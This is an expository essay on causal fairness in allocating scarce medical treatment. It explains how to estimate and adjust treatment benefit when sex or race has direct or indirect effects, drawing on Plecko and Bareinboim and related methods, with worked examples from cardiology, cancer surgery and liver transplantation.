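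If these devices were scarce and a hospital scored everyone as a man, women in this range would rank lower, and devices they would otherwise have received would go to men who benefit less. The first premise of the argument may well hold here, but the second does not, because the difference between men's and women's hearts is not the result of a wrong done to either group. Some guidelines now take sex into account. For patients with the conduction disorder that responds best to the device and a mid-range QRS duration, the *JCS/JHRS 2024 Guideline Focused Update on Management of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, from Japan, makes its strongest recommendation for women and a weaker one for men. Van Pelt and colleagues consider the uniform thresholds in other guidelines inequitable because they are based on early trials in which only about a fifth of the patients were women.

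Women can also gain less than men. Carotid endarterectomy is an operation that clears a narrowed artery in the neck to prevent strokes. In pooled trial data for patients with 50–69% narrowing, it lowered the risk of stroke by 10.0 percentage points in men and 3.0 in women, according to *Sex and hypertensive organ damage*. Women made up less than a third of the participants, and the result for women was statistically compatible with no benefit. If the difference is real, estimating women's benefit as if they were men would send more of them to surgery for a gain they would not receive. In the same analysis, 2.3% of women and 0.8% of men died around the time of surgery.

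The heart studies also show that a direct effect depends on what a hospital records. Women tend to have smaller hearts, so a signal that takes 140 milliseconds represents a greater delay in a typical woman than in a typical man. *Aetiology of Heart Failure, Rather than Sex, Determines Reverse LV Remodelling Response* examined 240 Dutch patients with the device. Six months later, the volume of the heart's main pumping chamber after each beat had shrunk by more than 15% in 70% of the women and 55% of the men. Once the researchers adjusted for body size and the cause of the heart failure, sex no longer predicted how much the heart improved. They found much the same in 818 Belgian patients.

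A larger analysis of 3,739 patients, *Heart Size Difference Drives Sex‐Specific Response to Cardiac Resynchronization Therapy* (Wijesuriya, Mehta and colleagues, 2024), gave a more mixed result. Among 1,308 patients with the same conduction disorder and no coronary cause for their heart failure, QRS duration relative to heart volume predicted response, but sex did not. Among all the patients, women still had about 1.4 times men's odds of responding after adjustment for heart volume and other characteristics. Everyone in both studies had the device, so the researchers measured how patients responded, not how much better they did than they would have without it.

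Suppose heart size does explain much of the difference in benefit. A hospital that does not record it will find a large direct effect of sex. If the hospital starts to record heart size and counts it as a mediator, much of that effect becomes indirect, and a rule that removes only the direct effect will no longer remove it. Women would move up the ranking although neither the patients nor the device had changed. The direct effect includes every cause the hospital did not measure, and no one can judge such a mixture just or unjust as a whole, so a hospital that calls the direct effect unfair needs to name the cause it objects to.

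### When one group receives worse care

Now suppose that women gain less from an operation because the hospital gives them poorer aftercare. Aftercare comes after the decision to operate, so it cannot be one of the mediators the hospital uses to make that decision, and its influence is part of the direct effect. The first two premises are plausible in this case. If the hospital ranks patients by unadjusted benefit, the poorer aftercare also causes women to receive fewer operations.

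The third premise is harder to defend. Suppose a woman and a man are competing for an operation. His benefit is 0.15. Hers is 0.12 with her present aftercare and would be 0.20 with the aftercare men receive, so the adjustment moves her above him in the ranking. If the hospital chooses her and her aftercare stays poor, the expected number of survivors is 0.03 lower than if it had chosen him, or three fewer per hundred such choices. If it also gives her the aftercare men receive, the expected number is 0.05 higher.

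The adjustment therefore gives an accurate forecast only if the hospital corrects the injustice for the patients it selects. Once the hospital has corrected it for everyone, new records will show women's benefit as 0.20, and the adjustment will have nothing left to remove. Someone could still defend the adjustment while aftercare remains poor by arguing that a hospital should not be able to cite its own bad care as a reason to treat fewer women. That is a serious argument, but acting on it means accepting some loss of life for the sake of fairness.

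A difference may be partly biological and partly unjust. Doctors had to take a position on this with lung function tests, although the tests do not measure treatment benefit. Doctors compare the air a patient can exhale with a prediction for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Black patients exhale less on average, and until recently the standard equations predicted lower values for them, which treated the difference as normal. In 2022 researchers introduced a single equation that averages across racial groups.

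Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, calculated how far the new equation moves the prediction for Black patients towards the old prediction for White patients:

share of the gap = (new prediction − old prediction for Black patients) ÷ (old prediction for White patients − old prediction for Black patients)

In data from a large American health survey, this share was about 62%. Using the equation amounts to assuming that 62% of the gap came from harmful exposures such as pollution and dangerous work, even though people often describe it as requiring no assumption about their size.

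Leaving a direct effect on benefit in place likewise treats none of it as unjust, while removing it treats all of it as unjust. A hospital that attributed 62% of the woman's shortfall to poor aftercare could raise her score from 0.12 to about 0.17 instead of 0.20. It would have to study its aftercare to find that percentage, which can't be worked out from the size of the direct effect.

Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that, by May 2026, medical societies had removed race from equations for lung function, kidney function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two societies kept race in their calculators for chest surgery and bone fractures. These two societies found that removing race would cause a disproportionate loss of accuracy, which they considered unfair to underserved groups.

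### When the records understate one group's severity

Removing a protected attribute can be harmful when the attribute corrects an error in the other data. Suppose benefit is 0.3 times true severity for everyone, but the hospital's test understates women's severity by 0.2. A model that estimates benefit from recorded severity r will find

benefit for men = 0.3r

benefit for women = 0.3(r + 0.2) = 0.3r + 0.06

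It will appear that being a woman has a direct effect of +0.06. In fact, surgery works equally well for men and women who are equally ill, and the extra 0.06 makes up for the faulty test. If the hospital removes the direct effect by scoring everyone as a man, it discards the correction:

| | Recorded severity | True severity | True benefit | Benefit after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
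| Man | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The woman is more ill and has more to gain, but the man now ranks above her. Scoring everyone as a woman would not help. It would add 0.06 to the man's score and leave hers at 0.24, so he would still be 0.03 ahead. The argument for removal fails at its first premise, because sex has changed what the hospital wrote down and not what surgery can do. (A hidden common cause can also create the appearance of a direct effect.)

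Creatinine causes a similar problem in liver allocation. Among German transplant recipients not on dialysis, women had lower creatinine than men (0.94 against 1.04 milligrams per decilitre) but worse estimated kidney function (52.1 against 69.0 millilitres per minute), according to *Systematic Sex-Based Inequity in the MELD Score-Based Allocation System for Liver Transplantation*.

Since July 2023, the American urgency score, MELD, has given every woman an extra 1.33 points. Removing the direct effect of sex from the score would take these points away. The correction may even be too small. In *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026) compared patients who joined the waiting list before and after the change and found no significant improvement in the survival gap between women and men. They point out that women of every height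 get the same extra points, although short women have higher death rates on the list, and that the points don't make it easier to find a donor liver of the right size.

Recording errors can also make a variable less informative for one group without shifting it by a fixed amount. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied this in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, using predictions of colorectal cancer for 77,836 adults, 69.1% of them Black. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history of the disease (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they did not know (7.2% against 4.4%), even though a slightly higher share of them developed the disease within ten years.

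A reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.80 for White participants but by 1.02 for Black participants. An algorithm that ignored race had to give family history the same weight for everyone, an odds ratio of 1.26. It underestimated the risk for Black participants, many of whom may have had affected relatives they did not know about. Black participants' share of the half of the sample with the highest predicted risk fell from 74.4% to 66.1% when race was left out, so fewer of them might have been offered screening.

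Zink and colleagues acknowledge that other factors may contribute to these results, though the pattern remained when they controlled for income, education and insurance. Because their algorithm predicts risk rather than benefit, a hospital would need separate evidence that errors in its own records distort its estimates of benefit. It could get some by measuring severity more accurately in a sample of patients. If women with a recorded severity of 0.6 turned out to have a true severity of about 0.8, the hospital should correct the records or keep the direct effect.

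### Whether anyone can vary sex and hold everything else fixed

A more basic objection is that a hospital cannot meaningfully ask what a woman's benefit would be if she were a man and nothing else had changed. Nobody can assign a patient a different sex or race the way a trial assigns a drug. Nilforoshan and colleagues trace this objection to the statistician Paul Holland's maxim "no causation without manipulation", and they cite Hu and Kohler-Hausmann for the point that an analyst who treats race as a cause must specify what changing a person's race would mean.

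The standard fairness model specifies which of a woman's characteristics change when she is scored as a man, but the rule is rather arbitrary. For the direct effect, she keeps whatever the hospital has recorded about her and takes on a typical man's values for everything else. Her score therefore reflects her own heart size if the hospital records it, and the larger heart of a typical man if it doesn't.

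Nilforoshan and colleagues note that researchers can sometimes avoid the difficulty by studying the perception of race, an approach they credit to Greiner and Rubin. For example, an experimenter can send employers identical job applications under different names. The same approach would work for a direct effect on a treatment decision, since a researcher could show doctors records that differ only in the patient's sex. It is much less useful for a direct effect on benefit. An operation's effect on an artery does not depend on anyone's beliefs about the patient, so perception can affect benefit only through the care that staff provide.

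Another response is to replace sex with the characteristics that explain its influence. Van Pelt and colleagues suggest selecting heart patients by QRS duration relative to heart size. If that measure accounted for the whole difference in benefit between women and men, a hospital would only need to compare patients with larger and smaller hearts, without asking what would happen if a woman were a man.

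A hospital could also use the same calculation without interpreting the result as an effect of sex. The quantity Δ(woman, z, w) − Δ(man, z, w) would then compare how much treatment helps women and men with matching records, not what would happen if a patient's sex were different. Removing the direct effect would mean scoring every patient with the figures for one group. But the hospital could no longer justify this by saying that sex had caused an unjust difference. It would have to argue that men and women with matching records should have equal chances of treatment even when one group gains more from it.

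## Estimating benefit in the hypothetical world

Once a hospital has judged a direct effect unfair, it needs to know how much each patient would benefit if that effect did not exist. Plecko and Bareinboim define the goal with two conditions. Let C₀ and C₁ be two settings of the protected attribute that differ only along the pathway the hospital considers unfair. Counterfactual benefit fairness holds when

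E[Y₁ − Y₀ under C₁ | x, z, w] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ under C₀ | x, z, w], for every x, z and w

and

P(treated | Δ = δ, men) = P(treated | Δ = δ, women), for every value of δ

If the hospital objects to every causal effect of sex, C₀ sets the patient's sex to male, C₁ sets it to female, and severity changes accordingly. If the hospital objects only to the direct effect, C₁ sets the patient's sex to female but holds severity at the level it would have had for a man.

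The equation for C₀ and C₁ requires that switching the attribute along the unfair pathway leave the average benefit of treatment unchanged for patients of every kind. It does not depend on the hospital's policy. Suppose again that surgery raises men's survival by w/3 and women's by only w/4. The condition then fails at every severity above zero, whether the team operates on everyone, on nobody or on a random half, because choosing different patients does not change how much surgery helps each patient. Plecko and Bareinboim therefore replace the benefit with an adjusted benefit, calculated so that it does not vary along the unfair pathway. The hospital ranks patients by this adjusted benefit, which meets the condition, although surgery still helps men more.

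The equation for the chances of treatment is benefit fairness again, but δ has to mean the adjusted benefit here, although the printed definition uses the symbol for the unadjusted one. Suppose men gain 0.05 more than women with the same record, and a man and a woman each have an actual benefit of 0.20. If the hospital scores everyone as a man, his score stays at 0.20 and hers rises to 0.25. With a cut-off of 0.22, the hospital treats her and not him. This breaks the condition if δ is the actual benefit, but not if it is the adjusted benefit, so only the adjusted reading fits the procedure that Plecko and Bareinboim recommend.

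In lecture slides on causal fairness, Plečko and Bareinboim give a stricter version, which requires that the attribute have no effect along the unfair pathway on the outcome with or without treatment. If sex changes survival by the same amount with and without surgery, the stricter version fails, but the version above holds because the benefit stays the same. The version above suits allocation better because allocation depends only on the benefit.

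### Removing the direct effect

A hospital can compute the adjusted benefit for the direct effect in five steps:

1. Using records of past patients, fit a model that predicts the outcome from the attribute, the confounders, the mediators and the treatment.
2. Choose a reference value of the attribute, such as "man".
3. For each new patient, enter the reference value in place of the patient's own sex, and leave the confounders and mediators as recorded.
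4. Predict the outcome with treatment and the outcome without it.
5. Subtract the prediction without treatment from the prediction with it.

In symbols,

adjusted benefit = E[Y | reference value, z, w, treated] − E[Y | reference value, z, w, untreated]

Suppose the model predicts these survival rates for patients of the same age with severe illness:

| | Without surgery | With surgery | Benefit |
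|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 40% | 75% | 0.35 |
| Woman | 50% | 80% | 0.30 |

With "man" as the reference value, a woman with this record has an adjusted benefit of 0.35, and a man's benefit stays at 0.35. The hospital must use the reference value in both predictions. If it changed the woman's sex only in the prediction with surgery, it would get 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25, which mixes the effect of sex on survival with the effect of sex on benefit.

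The model also has to allow the effect of treatment to differ between men and women. If a linear model only adds a fixed amount for being a man, changing a woman's sex shifts her predicted outcomes with and without treatment by the same amount, so her estimated benefit does not change, even if men benefit more. A linear model therefore needs a separate term for men who receive the treatment. Plecko and Bareinboim used gradient-boosted decision trees, which can find such differences without the analyst specifying them. In their application to intensive care, they set every patient's sex to male and left the measures of illness as recorded.

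These steps work because benefit is a fixed function of the recorded characteristics. Two women with the same record may differ in resilience, but they have the same benefit because it is an average over resilience. Plecko and Bareinboim prove that benefit can therefore enter the causal diagram like another outcome, with arrows from the attribute, the confounders and the mediators and no random variation of its own. To find what a man's benefit would be if his sex were changed along the direct route only, the hospital keeps his recorded age and severity and evaluates the same function with "woman" in place of "man". If the diagram is right about hidden common causes, the result is the benefit of actual women with his age and severity.

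Like benefit itself, adjusted benefit cannot be identified separately for each individual, so everyone with the same confounders and mediators gets the same adjusted benefit. The hospital also needs data from past patients in the reference group who had similar records, some treated and some not. Without them, the prediction is an extrapolation.

### Removing the indirect effect

The clinicians in the cancer example object to the indirect effect. They want to score women as if their cancers had gone undetected for as long as men's. To do that, the hospital needs to know how severe a particular woman's cancer would have been if she had been a man, which no record contains.

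The records do show how severity is distributed among men and among women, but many pairings of individuals fit the same two distributions. In the cancer model, a man's severity is √U and a woman's is 1 − √(1 − U), where U is the unrecorded background factor. If a man's severity were √(1 − U) instead, exactly as many men would have each level of severity, and the hospital's data would look the same. But the woman with the mildest cancer would now have had the most severe cancer as a man. Severity as a man could also depend on a background factor unrelated to the one that determines severity as a woman. For a woman whose severity is 0.4, the three possibilities give different answers:

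| Relation between a woman's severity and her severity as a man | Average severity as a man | Adjusted benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Same rank | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Opposite rank | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Unrelated | 0.67 | 0.22 |

A man with a severity of 0.7 has a benefit of 0.23. He ranks below her if women keep their rank, and above her in the other two cases. A randomised trial of surgery would not show which case is correct either, because it would not show what any woman's severity would have been as a man.

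Plecko and Bareinboim state in a remark that, in general, a hospital can compute the direct effect on benefit for each combination of recorded characteristics. For the indirect effect, it can compute how benefit would be distributed across a whole group, but it needs a further assumption to compute the value for a patient with a given record.

For the cancer example, they assume that women would have kept their relative order of severity. A woman whose cancer is more severe than those of 64% of women would, as a man, have had a cancer more severe than those of 64% of men. This is enough to find her severity as a man. The share of women with a severity below w is 1 − (1 − w)², and the share of men with a severity below v is v². Setting the shares equal gives

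v² = 1 − (1 − w)²

v = √(1 − (1 − w)²)

Surgery raises survival by a third of severity, so the adjusted benefit for a woman is

(1/3)√(1 − (1 − w)²)

| Woman's severity | Share of women with milder cancers | Severity as a man | Benefit | Adjusted benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 36% | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 64% | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | 91% | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

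The men's benefits are unchanged, and the women's adjusted benefits have the same distribution as the men's. The adjustment is largest for women with fairly mild cancers. It triples the benefit at a severity of 0.2 but raises it by only about a third at 0.7.

The assumption holds in the equations that Plecko and Bareinboim wrote for the example, but their account of screening gives a reason to doubt it in a real hospital. Suppose one woman attends screening and doctors find her cancer at a severity of 0.3, when without screening it would have reached 0.8. Another woman never attends, and doctors find her cancer at 0.5, just as they would have if she had been a man. Preserving ranks would give the two women adjusted benefits of 0.24 and 0.29, respectively, but the correct figures would be 0.27 and 0.17. The adjustment would put them in the wrong order because screening changed only the first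 woman's severity. A hospital that recorded attendance could do better by estimating how much screening lowers severity at diagnosis.

Confounders and additional mediators complicate the calculation. If women in the records are younger than men, the hospital should match a woman's rank among women of her age to the same rank among men of that age. Otherwise the adjustment would also remove differences due to age. If there are several mediators, a patient has a rank on each, and the hospital has to decide how to adjust them jointly.

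In their lecture slides, Plečko and Bareinboim warn against adjusting all the variables at once. Optimal transport can do this by moving one group's data onto the other group's distribution while changing the values as little as possible. In their example, the mediator has the same distribution in both groups, so there is no indirect effect to remove. Transporting the mediator and the outcome together makes a person's new mediator value depend on the outcome, which reverses the causal order and creates an indirect effect of −1/8. They instead adjust the variables in causal order, starting with the confounders if the spurious effect is also unfair, then the mediators among people with the same confounders, and finally the outcome.

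### Leaving the attribute out of the model

Leaving sex out of the model gives different rankings from fixing it at a reference value.

Suppose the benefit of an operation is 0.10, plus 0.20 if the illness is severe, plus 0.05 for men. Men make up 75% of severe patients and 25% of the rest. A model without sex estimates the average benefit at each level of severity:

severe: 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.3375

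not severe: 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.1125

Severity now appears to add 0.225 to the benefit instead of 0.20. The extra 0.025 is part of the effect of being a man, which the model has attributed to severity because severe patients are more often men. If the hospital includes sex in the model and then scores everyone as a man, it gets 0.35 and 0.15, which differ by the correct 0.20.

With only these two kinds of patient, both methods put severe patients first. Now add a trait that has nothing to do with sex or severity, such as a genetic marker, and that raises the benefit by 0.21. The hospital has one operation left and must choose between a severe patient without the trait and a non-severe patient with it:

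| | Severe, without the trait | Not severe, with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Sex fixed at "man" | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Sex left out | 0.3375 | 0.3225 |
| Actual benefit if both are men | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Actual benefit if both are women | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Leaving sex out of the model reverses the order. If the two patients are the same sex, the hospital chooses the one who gains less, even though fairness between men and women is not at issue. If the severe patient is a man and the other is a woman, his actual benefit is 0.35 and hers is 0.31. His is larger only because of the 0.05 that the hospital meant to disregard. The model without sex still ranks him first because its estimated effect of severity includes part of that 0.05.

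Omitting sex from the model can cause a worse error if doctors used to choose treatments partly by sex. For example, a group of patients with identical records might be half men and half women. Without treatment, 40% of the men and 60% of the women survive, and treatment raises survival by 20 percentage points for both. In the past, doctors treated 80% of the men and 20% of the women. Among treated patients, who are mostly men, 64% survived. Among untreated patients, who are mostly women, 56% survived. A model without sex would therefore estimate the benefit at 8 points instead of 20. Sex influenced both treatment and survival, so dropping it from the model biases the estimate as much as never having recorded it.

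Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed an early method from economics for avoiding such proxy effects. Models that set prices or decide who is eligible for a service are often not allowed to use race, gender or age, but they use variables that correlate with them, such as postal codes and credit scores. Banning those variables too would discard whatever legitimate information they carry. Pope and Sydnor instead include the protected characteristic when fitting the model, so that the other variables do not stand in for it, and then give everyone the same value of it when making predictions. They illustrated the method with data from an American programme that profiles unemployed workers to decide who should receive help finding a job. The method removes proxy effects and predicts more accurately than a model without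 the contested variables. Plecko and Bareinboim's adjustment for the direct effect applies the same idea to the difference between predictions with and without treatment.

The legal scholar Crystal Yang and the economist Will Dobbie take up this idea in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*. They point out that nearly all the inputs to an algorithm are correlated with race, so a rule against correlated inputs would leave almost nothing to predict with. They propose two statistical methods that remove both direct and proxy effects of race even when the inputs are correlated with it. One, which they call "minorities-as-whites", estimates how the other inputs predict the outcome among white people and applies the result to everyone. This amounts to choosing "white" as the reference value.

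According to the law review article *Race-Aware Algorithms*, experts disagree about how to define fairness but agree that hiding race or sex from a model does not prevent discriminatory effects, and that discarding the information makes bias harder to detect. The article adds that some scholars question whether methods that use race are lawful. Yang and Dobbie argue that their own methods uphold the American constitutional principle of equal protection, because the resulting scores do not treat people differently for belonging to a protected group. A hospital that fixes sex at a reference value could make a similar argument, because it uses sex to fit the model but does not need to know a new patient's sex to calculate the score.

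### Choosing the reference value

The definition does not specify whether the hospital should score everyone as a man or as a woman. In the example above, the choice does not affect the order of patients, because being a man adds 0.05 to the benefit at every severity. Scoring everyone as a woman instead of as a man therefore lowers every adjusted benefit by 0.05.

The choice does affect the order when the direct effect varies with severity. Take the earlier example in which opposite direct effects cancel on average, with a benefit of 0.10 for men and 0.15 for women when the illness is mild, and 0.25 and 0.20 when it is severe. Suppose that a trait unrelated to sex adds 0.08. A patient with mild illness and the trait then competes with a severely ill patient without it:

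| Reference value | Mild, with the trait | Severe, without the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Woman | 0.23 | 0.20 |

Using either reference value removes the direct effect, but the hospital would treat the severely ill patient under one and the mildly ill patient under the other. Both versions satisfy the definition, so the hospital cannot use the definition to choose between them.

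The reason for removing the effect can sometimes determine which reference value to use. If women benefit less because they receive poorer aftercare, scoring everyone as a man estimates the benefit with proper aftercare. Scoring everyone as a woman would estimate how much men would benefit if their aftercare were as poor as women's, which is not what the hospital wants to know. If the hospital cannot tell which group's figures the injustice has distorted, it cannot choose a reference value this way.

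An estimate of benefit could average over both values of the protected attribute. Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, propose this for models that classify people, such as credit-scoring systems. They run the model twice for each person, once with each value of the attribute, and take the mean of the two predictions. Each person's score therefore moves by half the difference between the predictions. Scoring everyone as a man would instead move women's scores by the whole difference and leave men's unchanged.

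Arévalo and Oliva did not design the method for treatment benefit, but a hospital could average the two benefits in the same way. This makes it easier to see what separates fixing an attribute from omitting it. Each score is a weighted average,

score = p × Δ(man, z, w) + (1 − p) × Δ(woman, z, w)

and the methods differ only in the weight p. For the example with a constant difference of 0.05 between men and women, they give:

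| Method | p | Severe | Not severe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score everyone as a man | 1 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Score everyone as a woman | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Average both | 1/2 | 0.325 | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| Leave sex out | Share of men among patients with the same record | 0.3375 | 0.1125 | 0.225 |

The last row assumes that past treatment decisions did not depend on sex. Any weight that is the same for every patient removes the direct effect without creating a proxy. Pope and Sydnor's approach can use the share of men in the whole population as this weight. Leaving sex out of the model makes the weight vary with the patient's record, so patients whose records are typical of men get more of the men's advantage.

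Arévalo and Oliva tested averaging with three kinds of model on standard income, reoffending and credit datasets. Averaging reduced the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions by up to 38%, and kept accuracy within half a percentage point of the original models. They also argue that the method makes these rates equal under mild assumptions. Those assumptions must be stronger than they sound, because averaging changes only how the model uses the attribute itself. If severity differs between men and women, their average scores will usually still differ, and most of the gap remained in the experiments. The method involves no causal model, so a hospital using it would still have to argue separately that its benefit estimates are causal and that the remaining differences are acceptable.

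Averaging is also harder to justify as a forecast. If a patient's estimated benefit is 0.12 with poor aftercare and 0.20 with good aftercare, the average of 0.16 is the expected benefit in a hospital where every patient has an even chance of either. No patient will be treated in such a hospital, though the actual hospital might defend the score as a compromise.

### The nearest fair world

Plecko and Bareinboim change one input and keep the rest of the patient's record. In *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser instead look for a whole population that resembles the real one as closely as possible, except that its unfair effects are zero or within a tolerance. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a poorer description of data from the other. In practice, they fit a statistical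 model to the data by maximum likelihood, but allow only versions of the model in which the unfair effects stay within the tolerance.

The analyst has to decide which parts of the model may change. Nabi and colleagues keep the outcome equation fixed, because a decision-maker usually cannot alter how people respond to a decision. They instead change the modelled distributions of the protected attribute and the mediators. They prove that the unfair effects on both decisions and outcomes are zero in the resulting population under any policy. This guarantee is broader than that of counterfactual benefit fairness, since Plecko and Bareinboim do not try to remove effects on the outcome that leave the benefit unchanged.

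The guarantee has a drawback when a new patient arrives. She comes from the real population, and nobody knows what her severity would have been in the fair one. Nabi and colleagues therefore ignore her recorded sex and severity, and either average over the values that a person with her background characteristics might have in the fair population or draw values at random from that population. In the cancer model, the team records only sex and severity. If surgery raised men's survival by w/3 and women's by w/4, and the team used this method to remove the direct effect, averaging would give every patient the same score. The team would then have no basis for choosing whom to treat, even though it could use severity to identify who benefits most.

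Nabi and colleagues measured the cost in a simulation with two successive decisions and 5,000 records. They compared the average outcome, on an arbitrary scale where higher is better, under two techniques for finding the best policy:

| | Existing decisions | Fair policy | Unrestricted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 4.82 | 6.10 | 7.22 |
| Value search | 4.82 | 6.27 | 7.62 |

Q-learning predicts the outcome of each possible decision and picks the best, while value search compares whole policies directly. With either technique, the fair policy improved on the existing decisions by a little over half as much as the unrestricted policy did. Removing the unfair effect and ignoring recorded characteristics could both have reduced the improvement, and the simulation does not separate their contributions.

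Another simulation by the same researchers suggests that discarding information can make predictions much less accurate. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2019) compared several ways of predicting an outcome while keeping the average direct effect of a protected attribute close to zero. The average squared error was 1.00 with no fairness constraint and 3.50 with the researchers' earlier method, which averages over the constrained variables. One improvement rewrites the model so that the unfair effect is a single coefficient, which the analyst can set to zero. This makes fitting much easier, but the predictions still average over some characteristics, and the error fell only to 3.38. A further method, which adjusts the whole distribution, including background characteristics, and uses each new person's full record, had an error of 1.17.

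This last method needs the new people's records during fitting, so a hospital would have to refit the model whenever new patients arrived. It also constrains only the average direct effect. It works partly by changing how much weight each kind of person has in the fair population, so it can bring the average to zero by giving more weight to people whose direct effect has the opposite sign. The model could still give men and women with the same record different predictions. Counterfactual benefit fairness does not allow this, because it requires the direct effect to be zero for every record.

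### Constraining the benefit estimate

A hospital can also build fairness into the benefit estimate from the start. Kim and Zubizarreta (2023), in *Fair and Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Policy Learning*, look for the formula that comes closest to people's actual gains, measured by average squared error, among formulas that satisfy a fairness constraint. The simplest constraint limits the difference between the groups' average estimated benefits:

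|average estimate for men − average estimate for women| ≤ tolerance

Nobody can observe individual gains, so Kim and Zubizarreta estimate the quantities they need from one model of outcomes and another of past treatment choices. Their method is doubly robust, which roughly means that it still works if one of the models is wrong.

In the cancer model, suppose the estimate may be any combination of a constant, severity and sex. With a tolerance of zero, the closest formula to the true benefit is

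men: w/3 − 1/18

women: w/3 + 1/18

Both groups then have an average estimate of 1/6. A tolerance of 1/18 would halve the correction, and a tolerance of 1/9 would remove it, because the true averages differ by exactly 1/9. The constrained estimate adds the same amount for every woman, whereas the rank-preserving adjustment adds an amount that depends on severity. For a woman with a severity of 0.4, the constrained estimate is 0.19 and the rank-preserving one is 0.27.

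The constrained estimate needs no assumption about how severe a woman's cancer would have been if she had been a man, but it no longer estimates anyone's benefit in a specified world. The constraint applies to the total difference between the groups, and makes the same correction whether that difference comes from age, screening or how men's and women's bodies respond to surgery. It also equalises only averages. Kim and Zubizarreta note that an analyst could constrain other features of the distributions, such as their spread, but the calculation would become much harder.

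They offer a narrower constraint that comes closer to removing a direct effect. The analyst names some legitimate factors, and men and women who match on those factors must have the same average estimated benefit. If severity is the only other characteristic in the model and the analyst calls it legitimate, setting the tolerance to zero means that men and women with the same severity must get the same estimate.

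In the example where men gain 0.05 more than women, this constraint gives severe patients 0.3375 and the others 0.1125, the same figures the hospital got by leaving sex out. The method fits a single value to all patients at each severity, and three quarters of the severe patients are men, so their higher benefit raises the estimate. The constraint prevents the error that arises when past doctors chose treatments by sex, because the models of outcomes and treatment choices can still use sex, but severity can still stand in for sex. To avoid that, the hospital has to estimate the benefit for men and women separately at each severity, then combine the two estimates with weights that do not depend on the share of men at that severity.

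## Allocating by adjusted benefit, and what it costs

A hospital that has calculated adjusted benefits still has to decide whom to treat. The simplest method, the adjusted-benefit rule, is to rank patients by adjusted benefit and treat them in order until the budget runs out. Plecko and Bareinboim also offer a group-threshold rule, which ranks patients by unadjusted benefit but uses different cut-offs for men and women.

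One algorithm covers both rules:

1. Calculate every patient's benefit and adjusted benefit.
2. If everyone with a positive unadjusted benefit fits within the budget, treat them all and stop.
3. Otherwise, find the adjusted benefit above which the share of patients equals the budget.
4. Under the adjusted-benefit rule, treat everyone above that cut-off and stop.
5. Under the group-threshold rule, set a limit on the gap between the shares of men and women treated. A regulator may prescribe the limit. If nobody does, use the gap that the adjusted-benefit rule would produce.
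6. Find the single cut-off on unadjusted benefit that spends the budget. If it keeps the gap within the limit, use it for everyone.
7. If it does not, lower the cut-off for the group with the smaller share treated and raise it for the other group, until the gap equals the limit or the lower cut-off reaches zero.

Because of step 2, the adjustment makes no difference unless treatment is scarce. Step 7 keeps the number of treatments constant. Suppose 30% of patients are women, and the gap is 10 points over the limit. The hospital raises the share of women who are treated by 10 × 0.7 = 7 points and lowers the share of men who are treated by 10 × 0.3 = 3 points. This brings the gap down to the limit, and women gain as many operations as men lose.

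### The cancer team under each rule

Once the cancer team has removed the indirect effect, adjusted benefit has the same distribution in both groups, so any cut-off selects equal shares of men and women. Plecko and Bareinboim print a cut-off of 1/4, which would leave some of the budget unspent. A man's benefit exceeds 1/4 if his severity exceeds 3/4, and only 1 − (3/4)² = 44% of men are that ill. To operate on half of the patients, the team needs a cut-off c that satisfies

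1 − (3c)² = 1/2

which gives c ≈ 0.236.

In the example for the group-threshold rule, regulators allow a gap of 20 points between the shares of men and women treated. A single cut-off produces a gap of 50 points, which is 30 too many. Because the groups are the same size, removing the excess means raising the share of women treated by 15 points and lowering the share of men by 15. The cut-offs that achieve this are 0.21 for men and 0.12 for women.

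The model's equations also give the cost in survival:

| Ranking | Men treated | Women treated | Severity cut-off for men | Severity cut-off for women | Alive after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted benefit, one cut-off | 75% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 52.5% |
| Group thresholds, 20-point limit | 60% | 40% | 0.63 | 0.37 | 52.2% |
| Adjusted benefit | 50% | 50% | 0.71 | 0.29 | 51.6% |

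Narrowing the gap from 50 points to 20 reduces the number of survivors by about 3 per 1,000 patients. Closing the remaining 20 points reduces it by about a further 6. The loss grows because the team has to swap patients whose gains differ more and more. At first it replaces a man who would gain 0.17 with a woman who would gain almost as much. By the time the shares are equal, it is turning away men who would gain 0.23 and operating on women who would gain 0.10.

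### What each rule achieves

Plecko and Bareinboim prove that, in the hypothetical world, no policy within the budget has a better average outcome than the adjusted-benefit rule. They use the same swapping argument that supports the algorithm for benefit fairness, with adjusted benefits in place of actual ones.

However, the adjusted figures describe benefits in a hypothetical world. In the cancer model, doctors find women's cancers later in that world than they actually do. The adjusted figures imply that the rule raises survival by 14.4 percentage points compared with no surgery, but the actual rise is 11.6. If women instead gained less because of poor aftercare, the hospital could at least bring about the hypothetical world by improving aftercare.

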